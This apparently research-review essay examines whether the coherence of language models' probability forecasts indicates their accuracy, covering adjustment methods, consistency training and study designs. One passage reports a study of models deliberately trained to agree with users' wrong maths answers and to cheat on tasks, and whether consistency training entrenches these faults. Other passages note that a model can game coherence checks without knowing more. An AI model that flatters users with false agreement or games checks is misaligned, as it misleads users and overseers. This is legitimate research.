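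Even if coherence and accuracy are strongly correlated across models, coherence doesn't reliably show which of two similarly coherent models is more accurate. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.92. If two models' coherence scores differ by one standard deviation, the more coherent model is the more accurate one about 95% of the time. If they differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the figure is about 63%. For that same gap, a correlation of 0.62 would lower the figure to about 55%.

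### The weaker answers of one model

A correlation across models also does not imply that a model's contradictory answers are its least accurate ones. Suppose one model makes small errors on every question and another makes large ones. The second will be less coherent and less accurate on average. But if its errors are equally large on all topics, the size of the contradiction on a given question depends only on how those errors combine, so it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on that topic.

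Evidence on this has to come from comparing questions within one model. Potash made this kind of comparison and found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, although the same-judgment confound explains part of them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also reports that a model's answer is more likely to be correct when its confidence in that answer is coherent with its confidence in the alternatives. The researchers asked about each alternative separately, so the model could not simply make the numbers add up.

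In forecasting, such a correlation could also arise because some events are harder to predict than others. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this has an expected squared error of 0.25. For an event with a 5% chance, it is 0.0475. Random errors can also be largest for answers near 0.5, making contradictions larger there too. A model's least coherent answers would then have the largest squared errors, even if its probabilities were equally accurate for every event apart from the random errors.

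## What happens to accuracy when coherence is enforced

Correlations cannot show whether contradictions make forecasts worse or merely accompany a lack of knowledge. Making the forecasts coherent and then measuring their accuracy again can help distinguish the two. If contradictions are themselves errors, removing them should improve accuracy. If coherence is only a sign of knowledge, enforcing it should add little accuracy, and coherence should stop identifying the better forecasters, because the uninformed ones' forecasts will now be coherent too.

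Adjusting a forecast to fit related ones also uses the information in those extra answers. Averaging several noisy estimates usually improves accuracy whether or not the result is coherent, so the experiment needs to compare the adjusted forecasts with plain averaging.

### Adjusting forecasts to fit related ones

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts another forecaster's answers, and tested it on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the program generates related questions, collects the model's forecast for each separately, and finds the coherent set of probabilities with the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts. It then returns the adjusted forecast for the original question only. For a question and its paraphrase, the program averages the two forecasts on the log-odds scale. If the model gives 0.7 for one wording and 0.4 for the other, the program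 returns 0.555.

One round of adjustment does not guarantee coherence, even on the rule the program uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still differ because it compares each question with its own paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues therefore ran the program on its own output, up to four times. Using all ten of their checks this way would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. For expected evidence, they made up to four adjustments in a row, each with a new related question.

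The table shows results on news questions after four rounds. The first five numeric columns give average violations on the arbitrage score, and lower is better in every numeric column.

| Rule used for adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
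| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Violations of the targeted rules fell by 50% to 90%, but the effects on accuracy and on the other rules were mixed. Adjusting for negation doubled the violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Adjusting for expected evidence reduced violations of all ten rules and improved the Brier score by 6%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program does not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other checks.

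The quality of the extra answers may explain the difference. Paraphrased questions provide more estimates of the same probability, and averaging them removes some noise. Negated questions also provide estimates, but these may be worse if the model finds negation harder to interpret. If two estimates are each right on average and have independent errors, with mean squares s₁² and s₂², their average has a mean squared error of (s₁² + s₂²)/4. Averaging therefore removes the contradiction but makes the forecast less accurate than the first estimate alone if s₂² is more than three times s₁².

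### Why the projection result did not guarantee a gain

The projection result guarantees that the nearest coherent set of probabilities has a lower total error than the original set. ArbitrageForecaster returns one forecast from each set, and that forecast can become less accurate. If the model gives 0.9 for A and 0.5 for "not A", the program changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows the squared errors before and after this change.

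| | If A happens | If A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 0.010 → 0.063 | 0.810 → 0.563 |
| Forecast for "not A" | 0.250 → 0.063 | 0.250 → 0.563 |
| Total | 0.260 → 0.125 | 1.060 → 1.125 |

If A happens, the total error falls but the forecast for A gets worse. If A does not happen, both effects reverse. The total can rise because the table uses squared error, while the program maximizes the guaranteed gain in the logarithmic score, which is 0.223 in both cases. Ordinary projection would change the forecasts to 0.7 and 0.3 and lower the total squared error by 0.08 whether or not A happened. But if A happened, the squared error for A would still rise from 0.01 to 0.09.

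The theorem also covers only the answers that the program adjusts together. It doesn't imply that the new forecast for A will be consistent with the model's forecast for "A and B", which may be why violations of other rules could increase.

Even when the guarantee applies, the gain is often small. GPT-4o mini's average negation violation is 0.036. For probabilities near 50%, this means that its answers for an event and its negation add up to about 19 percentage points more or less than 100%. Projecting two such answers onto the nearest coherent pair would lower their mean squared error by about 0.009, or 5% of the model's Brier score.

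### Coherence compared with averaging and reasoning

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* separates these effects better because it compares several methods on the same forecasts. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast these too. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and the size of the contradictions.

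| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Specially trained model reconciles the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but projection improved accuracy only slightly and the other method reduced it. Averaging ten runs left about half of the contradictions, yet improved accuracy more than twice as much as projection did. Contradictions therefore seem to be real errors, but only a small part of GPT-5.1's total error. The improvement from averaging also suggests that random variation caused some of the contradictions and some of the inaccuracy.

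The specially trained model was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Its input was the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's evidence and reasoning for each. Its training gave roughly equal weight to three goals: a low Brier score on events that had already resolved, few contradictions, and small changes to the original forecasts. Because the training also rewarded accuracy, the 9.3% gain cannot all be attributed to coherence.

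Most of the gain depended on the evidence and reasoning. When the researchers trained the model on the questions and probabilities alone, the improvement shrank to 2.7%, about the same as from projection. A contradiction may be useful mainly because it shows that two answers relied on different evidence. For example, a search about whether a candidate will win by 5% might find a poll that a search about whether they will win at all had missed. A model that reads both answers can use the poll for both forecasts, whereas projection uses only the probabilities.

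### Training a model to agree with itself

Researchers could also train the model to be coherent instead of correcting its answers afterward. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as a training penalty, which trainers could calculate without knowing any outcomes. He suggests having a second model search for new sets of events that expose contradictions, and describing each event in several ways so that the penalty also applies when forecasts change with the wording. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding groups of related answers instead of scoring each answer separately. These proposals come without training experiments, and Andrews argues that the penalty should only supplement other goals, because beliefs can be coherent but arbitrary.

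Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training language models to be consistent. In one version of their method, training maximizes

performance on the original task + λ × consistency between related answers,

where λ sets the importance of consistency. The first term is necessary because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They also warn that enforcing consistency could harm performance on tasks where the right answer depends on context, and they leave the size of this effect as an open question.

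Training a model for a simpler kind of consistency can make it less accurate. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model on its own answers or teach it to respond similarly to related prompts. They used 108 models they had deliberately trained to have faults. One fault was agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this fault in only 12% to 42% of runs, and made it worse more often than better. It was more likely to reduce less stable faults, and two of the methods reduced cheating on tasks in 80% of runs.

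Africa and Mani argue that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. Suppose a model is trained on two questions, each with two possible answers, using the majority answer from three independent attempts. If each attempt at the first question has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each attempt at the second has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Training on these majorities would make the model more accurate on the first question and less accurate on the second. Koriat found a similar pattern in people's consistent answers. However, Africa and Mani found that training on model-generated answers explained much of the reduction in unstable faults, even without selecting the most consistent ones.

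Making a model's answers more consistent can also raise its accuracy, even without correct answers to learn from. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems to make them fit together better, using its other answers as examples. Its accuracy on 200 new problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Some of this gain may come from the worked examples in the prompt, which can show a small model how to lay out a solution.

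The reverse experiment is to train for accuracy and then measure coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training a model on the outcomes of events reduced its violations on the arbitrage score, even though, as Andrews points out, the training did not target consistency. This fits the idea that coherence is partly a by-product of forecasting skill. Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes's rule and found that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Teaching a model to reason correctly is closer to what causes accuracy than rewarding it for answers that happen to agree.

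### Passing the checks without knowing more

A model rewarded only for coherence can score well without learning about the world. It can answer 0.5 to every question, which passes seven of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues. The other three checks rule this out, but a model can still pass all ten by choosing one detailed possible future and answering 1 to whatever happens in it and 0 to everything else, because those answers satisfy every rule of probability. If an event in that future has a 70% chance of happening, the model's expected Brier score on it is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by answering 0.7.

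High confidence can have a similar effect. Matta and colleagues compared two measures of a model's confidence: the probability it stated, and how often 16 of its answers agreed. On questions that take two steps to answer, confidence in the whole answer should not exceed confidence in the second step once the first is known. Stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, and agreement between answers broke it on 31%. But stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 83% for agreement. Stated confidence looked more coherent because it was nearly always close to 1, and a confidence of 1 in both steps and in the whole answer is coherent. It did badly on another rule, that the model's confidence in competing answers to the same question should add up to 1. The total was off by about 5 on average.

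People can also pass coherence checks without knowing more, by adjusting one answer to fit another. Students in the general-knowledge study could do this when related questions came together. Models can do the same when they see all the options at once, so the sum of their probabilities no longer indicates whether they know the answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* therefore asked about each option separately and rescaled the answers afterwards, which produced better-calibrated confidence than asking about all the options together. Collins and colleagues similarly advise spacing related questions apart and correcting people's answers later.

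Asking each question in a separate session solves the problem only if the model was not rewarded for coherence during training, because training changes how it responds in every session. A student who aligns their answers on one questionnaire may contradict themselves again when the questions are far apart. But a model that has learned to answer 0.5 whenever it is unsure will do so in every session, so separating the questions will not bring the contradictions back.

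### When the check becomes the target

The ArbitrageForecaster results show that optimizing forecasts to pass a check can make the check useless as a signal of accuracy. Across the five versions in the table, including the unadjusted model, negation violations and Brier scores have a rank correlation of −0.7, so the versions that looked more coherent on negation tended to be less accurate. The version with the fewest negation violations has the worst Brier score of the five. For all ten checks combined, the correlation is 0.9, and the most coherent version is also the most accurate. Five versions of one model are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the contrast is large.

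This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing it. Paleka and colleagues warn that it could affect models trained for consistency. They suggest training on a random selection of checks, or using an adversary that generates checks the model is likely to fail. Both make it harder for the model to learn a trick for one rule, but neither prevents it from making forecasts that are consistent with each other and still inaccurate.

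Checks left out of training should stay informative for longer. None of the five versions targeted the conditional rule, and its violations still had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the Brier score. But Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will teach models to follow rules they weren't trained on. If it does so without making models better informed, the unused checks will lose their value too.

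## Testing whether the human explanation applies to a set of models

A finding about people applies to language models if the same mechanism produces it in both, or if there is evidence that the differences between people and models do not matter. Researchers have to test for the mechanism itself, because random errors or general capability could produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy in models even if the human mechanism is absent.

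### When a finding carries over

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* is about this problem. Trott's review of it, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes its main example. Aflatoxins, a group of poisons produced by mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to see which animal people resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. Late in that process, mice neutralize the poisons very effectively but rats and people do not, so rats were the better guide to the effect on people.

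Steel's method is to compare two populations at the stages where they are most likely to differ. In the human explanation, people who lack knowledge or consider few cases give scattered answers, which contradict one another. Whether models' answers scatter in this way is doubtful, because a model that doesn't know an answer may repeat the same mistake every time.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives mathematical conditions for when researchers can apply the results of an experiment to another population. Suppose a treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people in Los Angeles, and that 70% of people in New York are older. If age is the only difference that matters, the treatment should help 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%, of New Yorkers. But suppose the researchers recorded language skills, which tend to increase with age, instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire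 those skills earlier, New Yorkers and Angelenos with equal skills will differ in age, and adjusting for skills will give the wrong answer.

An incoherence score, like language skill in this example, is useful only as a sign of something else. A person and a model can have the same score for different reasons. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three ways populations can differ, and any of them could apply here. Models may vary less in knowledge than people do, the same lack of knowledge may cause fewer contradictions in models, or it may cause none at all. Adjusting for how much models vary would solve only the first problem.

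Steel also describes a problem called the extrapolator's circle. To establish that people respond to a poison as rats do, researchers may have to learn so much about people that they no longer need the rats. Similarly, to test the human explanation on models, researchers must measure the models' accuracy on questions with known answers, which is already a good guide to their future accuracy. The test is therefore worthwhile only if its result also applies where accuracy is unknown, such as to a new model or a new subject area.

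Khosrowi warns that this kind of prediction is especially difficult. The aflatoxin research helped explain cancers that doctors had already seen in people exposed to the poison. By contrast, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region but fail in another where people use them for fishing. Researchers could not learn this from data collected before anyone in the second region had a net. A link between coherence and accuracy in this year's models could also disappear in next year's.

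The link between incoherence and inaccuracy in human forecasters also depends on differences in what they know or how many cases they consider. Repeated sessions with one model lack these differences, so the test needs models that differ in what they have learned or how they reason.

### Repeating each prompt

The researcher starts by asking every question several times in separate sessions, with the same wording and settings, to measure decoding noise. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, GPT-5.4 forecast 50 Polymarket questions five times each, and the standard deviation of its answers to each question averaged 0.041. If its answers for A, B and "A or B" had independent errors of this size, the squared gap between P(A) + P(B) and P(A or B) would average 3 × 0.041², or about 0.005, even if the model had no stable contradictions.

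Running a model repeatedly on the same question also makes it possible to estimate how much of its incoherence is noise. Averaging ten runs removes 90% of what decoding noise adds to a squared gap. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 produced a 42% reduction in violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. If the violations are measured as squared gaps, noise caused about 47% of the total (0.42/0.9).

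The pattern of noise in a model's answers can favour one human explanation over the other, but the amount of noise cannot. If answers vary mostly on questions the model gets wrong, this favours the knowledge account. If answers vary less and become more accurate when the model reasons more, this favours the effort account. If the variation is similar on easy and hard questions and depends mainly on the temperature setting, this favours neither.

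This step can go wrong when a model searches the web, because each run may find different articles. The answers then vary partly because the information differs, not only because the model chooses words at random. Giving the model the same articles in every run solves this. Some software also returns a stored reply when it receives the same prompt again, which makes a model look perfectly stable.

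### Changing the wording and adding irrelevant remarks

Next, the researcher asks each question in several wordings, adds irrelevant remarks, such as a comment about coffee, and runs each version several times. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions and found that up to half of the variation in whether a model answered correctly came from differences between versions of the same question. They ran each version only once, so this share may include decoding noise.

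If changes in wording mainly affect answers to questions the model cannot answer reliably, that supports the knowledge account. If the effort account is right, these changes should matter less when the model reasons more. Romanou and colleagues found only a small reduction. Typos and similar changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 2.79 percentage points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step. If a remark shifts answers by the same amount whether or not the model knows the subject, the resulting incoherence is not evidence about the model's knowledge or effort.

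The versions of the prompt must differ only in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends keeping the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same across versions. Telling the model to think step by step in only some versions changes the amount of reasoning as well as the wording.

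The result also depends on which prompt changes a researcher tests. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six benchmarks, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. A researcher who tested only paraphrases would conclude that wording hardly matters to this model.

A single change in wording also altered the accuracy ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they have not shown whether their coherence ranking of 15 models would stay the same if they asked the questions differently. This would be worth checking before choosing a model by its coherence.

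Testing every combination of question, wording and run quickly becomes expensive. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which of the three causes the most variation. In one of Messing's tests, asking each question three times in the same words led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error in estimating a model's average accuracy as spending the same budget on more questions and then more wordings. The best plan for measuring coherence may differ because it depends on how the model's answers vary.

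### Asking related questions apart and together

The third step is to ask related questions in separate sessions and then together in one prompt. In the general-knowledge study, spacing related questions apart made students' coherence a better predictor of their accuracy, because students who were guessing could no longer make their answers consistent with each other.

The knowledge account predicts the same pattern in models. On subjects a model knows, its answers should be coherent whether the questions are asked together or in separate sessions. On subjects it doesn't know, its answers should be much less coherent in separate sessions, so coherence should predict accuracy better when the questions are asked separately. The effort account predicts that more reasoning will reduce the difference between the two conditions, because a model that thinks of the related events by itself doesn't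 need to see them in the prompt. If asking the questions together removes nearly all contradictions but doesn't make the answers more accurate, the model is only making its numbers consistent with each other, which favours neither account.

Separate sessions are essential because a model can read its earlier answers as long as they remain in the conversation, no matter how many other questions come in between. The researcher should also turn off any feature that carries information between sessions.

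Mistakes in the questions can look like mistakes by the model. If a question about "A or B" has a slightly later deadline than the questions about A and B, the three probabilities do not have to add up. Researchers often use another model to write related questions, so someone needs to check them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reviewed 50 groups of questions of each type and found no errors. If 5.8% of the groups were faulty, the chance of finding none in 50 would be about 5% (0.942⁵⁰). The review therefore makes an error rate above about 6% unlikely, but it could easily have missed a rate of 2% or 3%.

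### Changing the reasoning budget

To test the effort account, the researcher varies how much a model reasons while keeping the model and the questions the same. The account predicts that more reasoning will reduce contradictions and improve accuracy on other questions.

The researcher should run this step on problems that supply all the necessary facts and on questions that require facts the model may lack. If more reasoning helps only with the first kind, effort matters when the model has the facts it needs, but missing knowledge limits the model on the second kind. If supplying the facts improves coherence and accuracy at every reasoning level, the result favours the knowledge account. If more reasoning makes answers more coherent but no more accurate on other questions, neither account explains the improvement in coherence, and the model may only have checked that its numbers add up.

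Effort settings are not comparable between models. Potash ran Grok 4.7 at its low setting and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium, but Grok wrote about 7,200 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol only 400. The two most coherent of his seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoned the least. The effort account could still be true, because the models also differ in their training, and a more capable model may need less reasoning to solve the same problem. Comparing one model at two settings removes these differences, as long as the higher setting produces more reasoning.

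Each setting also needs repeated runs. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell whether more reasoning has removed stable contradictions or only made the answers less random.

### Measuring accuracy on separate questions

The first four steps look for the causes of incoherence. To test whether coherence indicates skill, the researcher has to compare it with accuracy on questions that weren't used to score coherence, which avoids the same-judgment confound. A simple way is to split the topics in half, measure coherence on one half and accuracy on the other, and then swap them. Zhu and colleagues did something similar in their poker experiments.

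The knowledge account implies that a model's coherence on one question about an election will predict its accuracy on other questions about that election better than its accuracy on questions about oil prices. The effort account implies that coherence on one subject will also predict accuracy on unrelated subjects, because a model that reasons carefully should do so on every subject. If coherence predicts accuracy only when both are scored on the same answers, the result supports neither account.

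The division has to keep related questions in the same half. If "Will the party win the election?" is in one half and "Will the party lose the election?" is in the other, the scores are not really separate. Leaked outcomes can also distort the accuracy scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that, on questions about the real world, people with different sources of information can reason equally well and still differ in accuracy. The same is true of models with different search tools or training cutoffs, so all the models should receive the same information where possible.

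The models should also answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* distinguishes variation among a model's answers to one question from variation caused by the choice of questions. Comparing models on the same questions can greatly reduce the effect of that choice.

To check the procedure, a researcher can treat 30 runs of a single model as 30 judges and calculate the correlation between their coherence on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other. All the runs have the same knowledge, so the correlation should be close to zero. If it is clearly positive, something must connect the two halves, such as search results that a run uses for both.

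Most existing comparisons include too few models to reliably detect a correlation of 0.41, the figure for users of Good Judgment Open. A study would need about 45 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. Potash tested 7 models, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15, and Feng tested 21, and some of these models were closely related.

### Controlling for general capability

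More capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so the last step is to compare models of similar capability. If coherence still predicts accuracy among them, it provides information that benchmark scores don't. If it doesn't, choosing the model with the higher benchmark score would work just as well as choosing the more coherent one.

Controlling for general capability is a problem because most tests of it measure knowledge and reasoning, which are supposed to connect coherence with accuracy. Suppose some models are more coherent and more accurate because they know more facts. Comparing only models with equal scores on a factual test would then remove the link between coherence and accuracy, even though knowledge explains it.

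Separate tests of knowledge and reasoning can help distinguish the knowledge account from the effort account. If the link between incoherence and inaccuracy disappears among models with equal factual knowledge but remains among those with equal reasoning ability, the result favours the knowledge account. The opposite result favours the effort account, but only indirectly, because reasoning ability is not the same as the amount of reasoning a model does. If the link disappears in both comparisons, knowledge and reasoning ability are probably too closely related to separate with the available models.

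A link that remains after these comparisons is not conclusive either, because every benchmark measures capability imperfectly.

### An invented example with two models

The following numbers are invented. Two models give probabilities for many groups of events A, B and "A or B", where A and B cannot both happen. The additivity gap is P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), which is zero for a coherent judge. The table separates each model's average squared gap into three parts, which add up to the total if they are independent.

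| Average squared gap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Part from decoding noise | 0.0090 | 0.0005 |
| Part from wording | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| Remaining contradiction | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |
| Total in a single run | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |
| After averaging ten runs with the same wording | 0.0039 | 0.0076 |
| After averaging ten wordings, one run each | 0.0021 | 0.0062 |

Model B looks more coherent in single runs. Averaging ten runs divides the part from decoding noise by ten and leaves the other two parts unchanged, so model A's total falls to 0.0009 + 0.0020 + 0.0010 = 0.0039. Model B's total hardly changes because little of it was noise, so model A now looks about twice as coherent. Averaging just two runs would already reverse the order, with totals of 0.0075 for model A and about 0.0078 for model B.

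To find the three parts, a researcher could use five wordings and run each of them four times. For every group of events, this gives 20 gaps. Let V₁ be the variance between runs with the same wording, V₂ the variance between the averages for the five wordings, and M² the square of the average of all 20 gaps. After averaging these quantities over many groups of events,

decoding noise = V₁

wording = V₂ − V₁/4

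remaining contradiction = M² − V₂/5.

The subtractions remove the decoding noise that remains after averaging four runs and the effect of wording that remains after averaging five wordings. For model A, V₁ would be about 0.0090, V₂ about 0.00425 and M² about 0.00185, so the formulas give 0.0090, 0.0020 and 0.0010, as in the table. With only a few groups of events, these estimates would be imprecise and could be negative.

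### Which part tracks skill

The table does not show which model is more accurate. Contradictions account for very little of either model's error. Correcting the answers from a single run would lower the Brier score by the squared gap divided by nine, about 0.0013 for model A and 0.0009 for model B. Any substantial difference in accuracy has to come from how much relevant information the models' forecasts reflect.

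Model B's remaining contradictions could come from ignorance or from a fixed habit. If model B knew the subject well but added about 8 percentage points whenever a question contained the word "or", this alone would produce a squared gap of 0.0060 without affecting its answers to simple questions. Model A might know nothing about the particular events and take every answer from one table of past data, like the counting program described earlier. Decoding noise could likewise reflect either a high temperature setting or uncertainty about the facts.

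The gaps would be the same in all these cases. To find out which part is related to skill, a researcher has to measure each part in many models and compare it with the models' accuracy on separate questions. If accuracy is related to the remaining contradictions but not to decoding noise, for example, a coherence test should average many runs before scoring a model. If accuracy is related to the noise, averaging would remove the information that helps predict accuracy.

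Potash's results show how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart with a few models. He separated the contradictions that persisted across three wordings from those that changed. He ran each wording only once, so the part that changed also includes decoding noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average incoherence, 0.26 in log-odds, and similar amounts of noise. But the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, and Gemini's answers were also less accurate, with an average error of 0.73 compared with 0.41 for GLM.

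This comparison suggests that persistent contradictions are a better sign of inaccuracy than noise, but DeepSeek V4-Pro does not fit the pattern. Its persistent part was 0.27, nearly the same as Gemini's, yet its average error was only 0.37. Across all seven models, error had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the persistent part and 0.75 with the noise. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would require about 0.79 with this few models. Potash also calculated the errors from some of the same answers as the incoherence scores, so the two measures are not independent.
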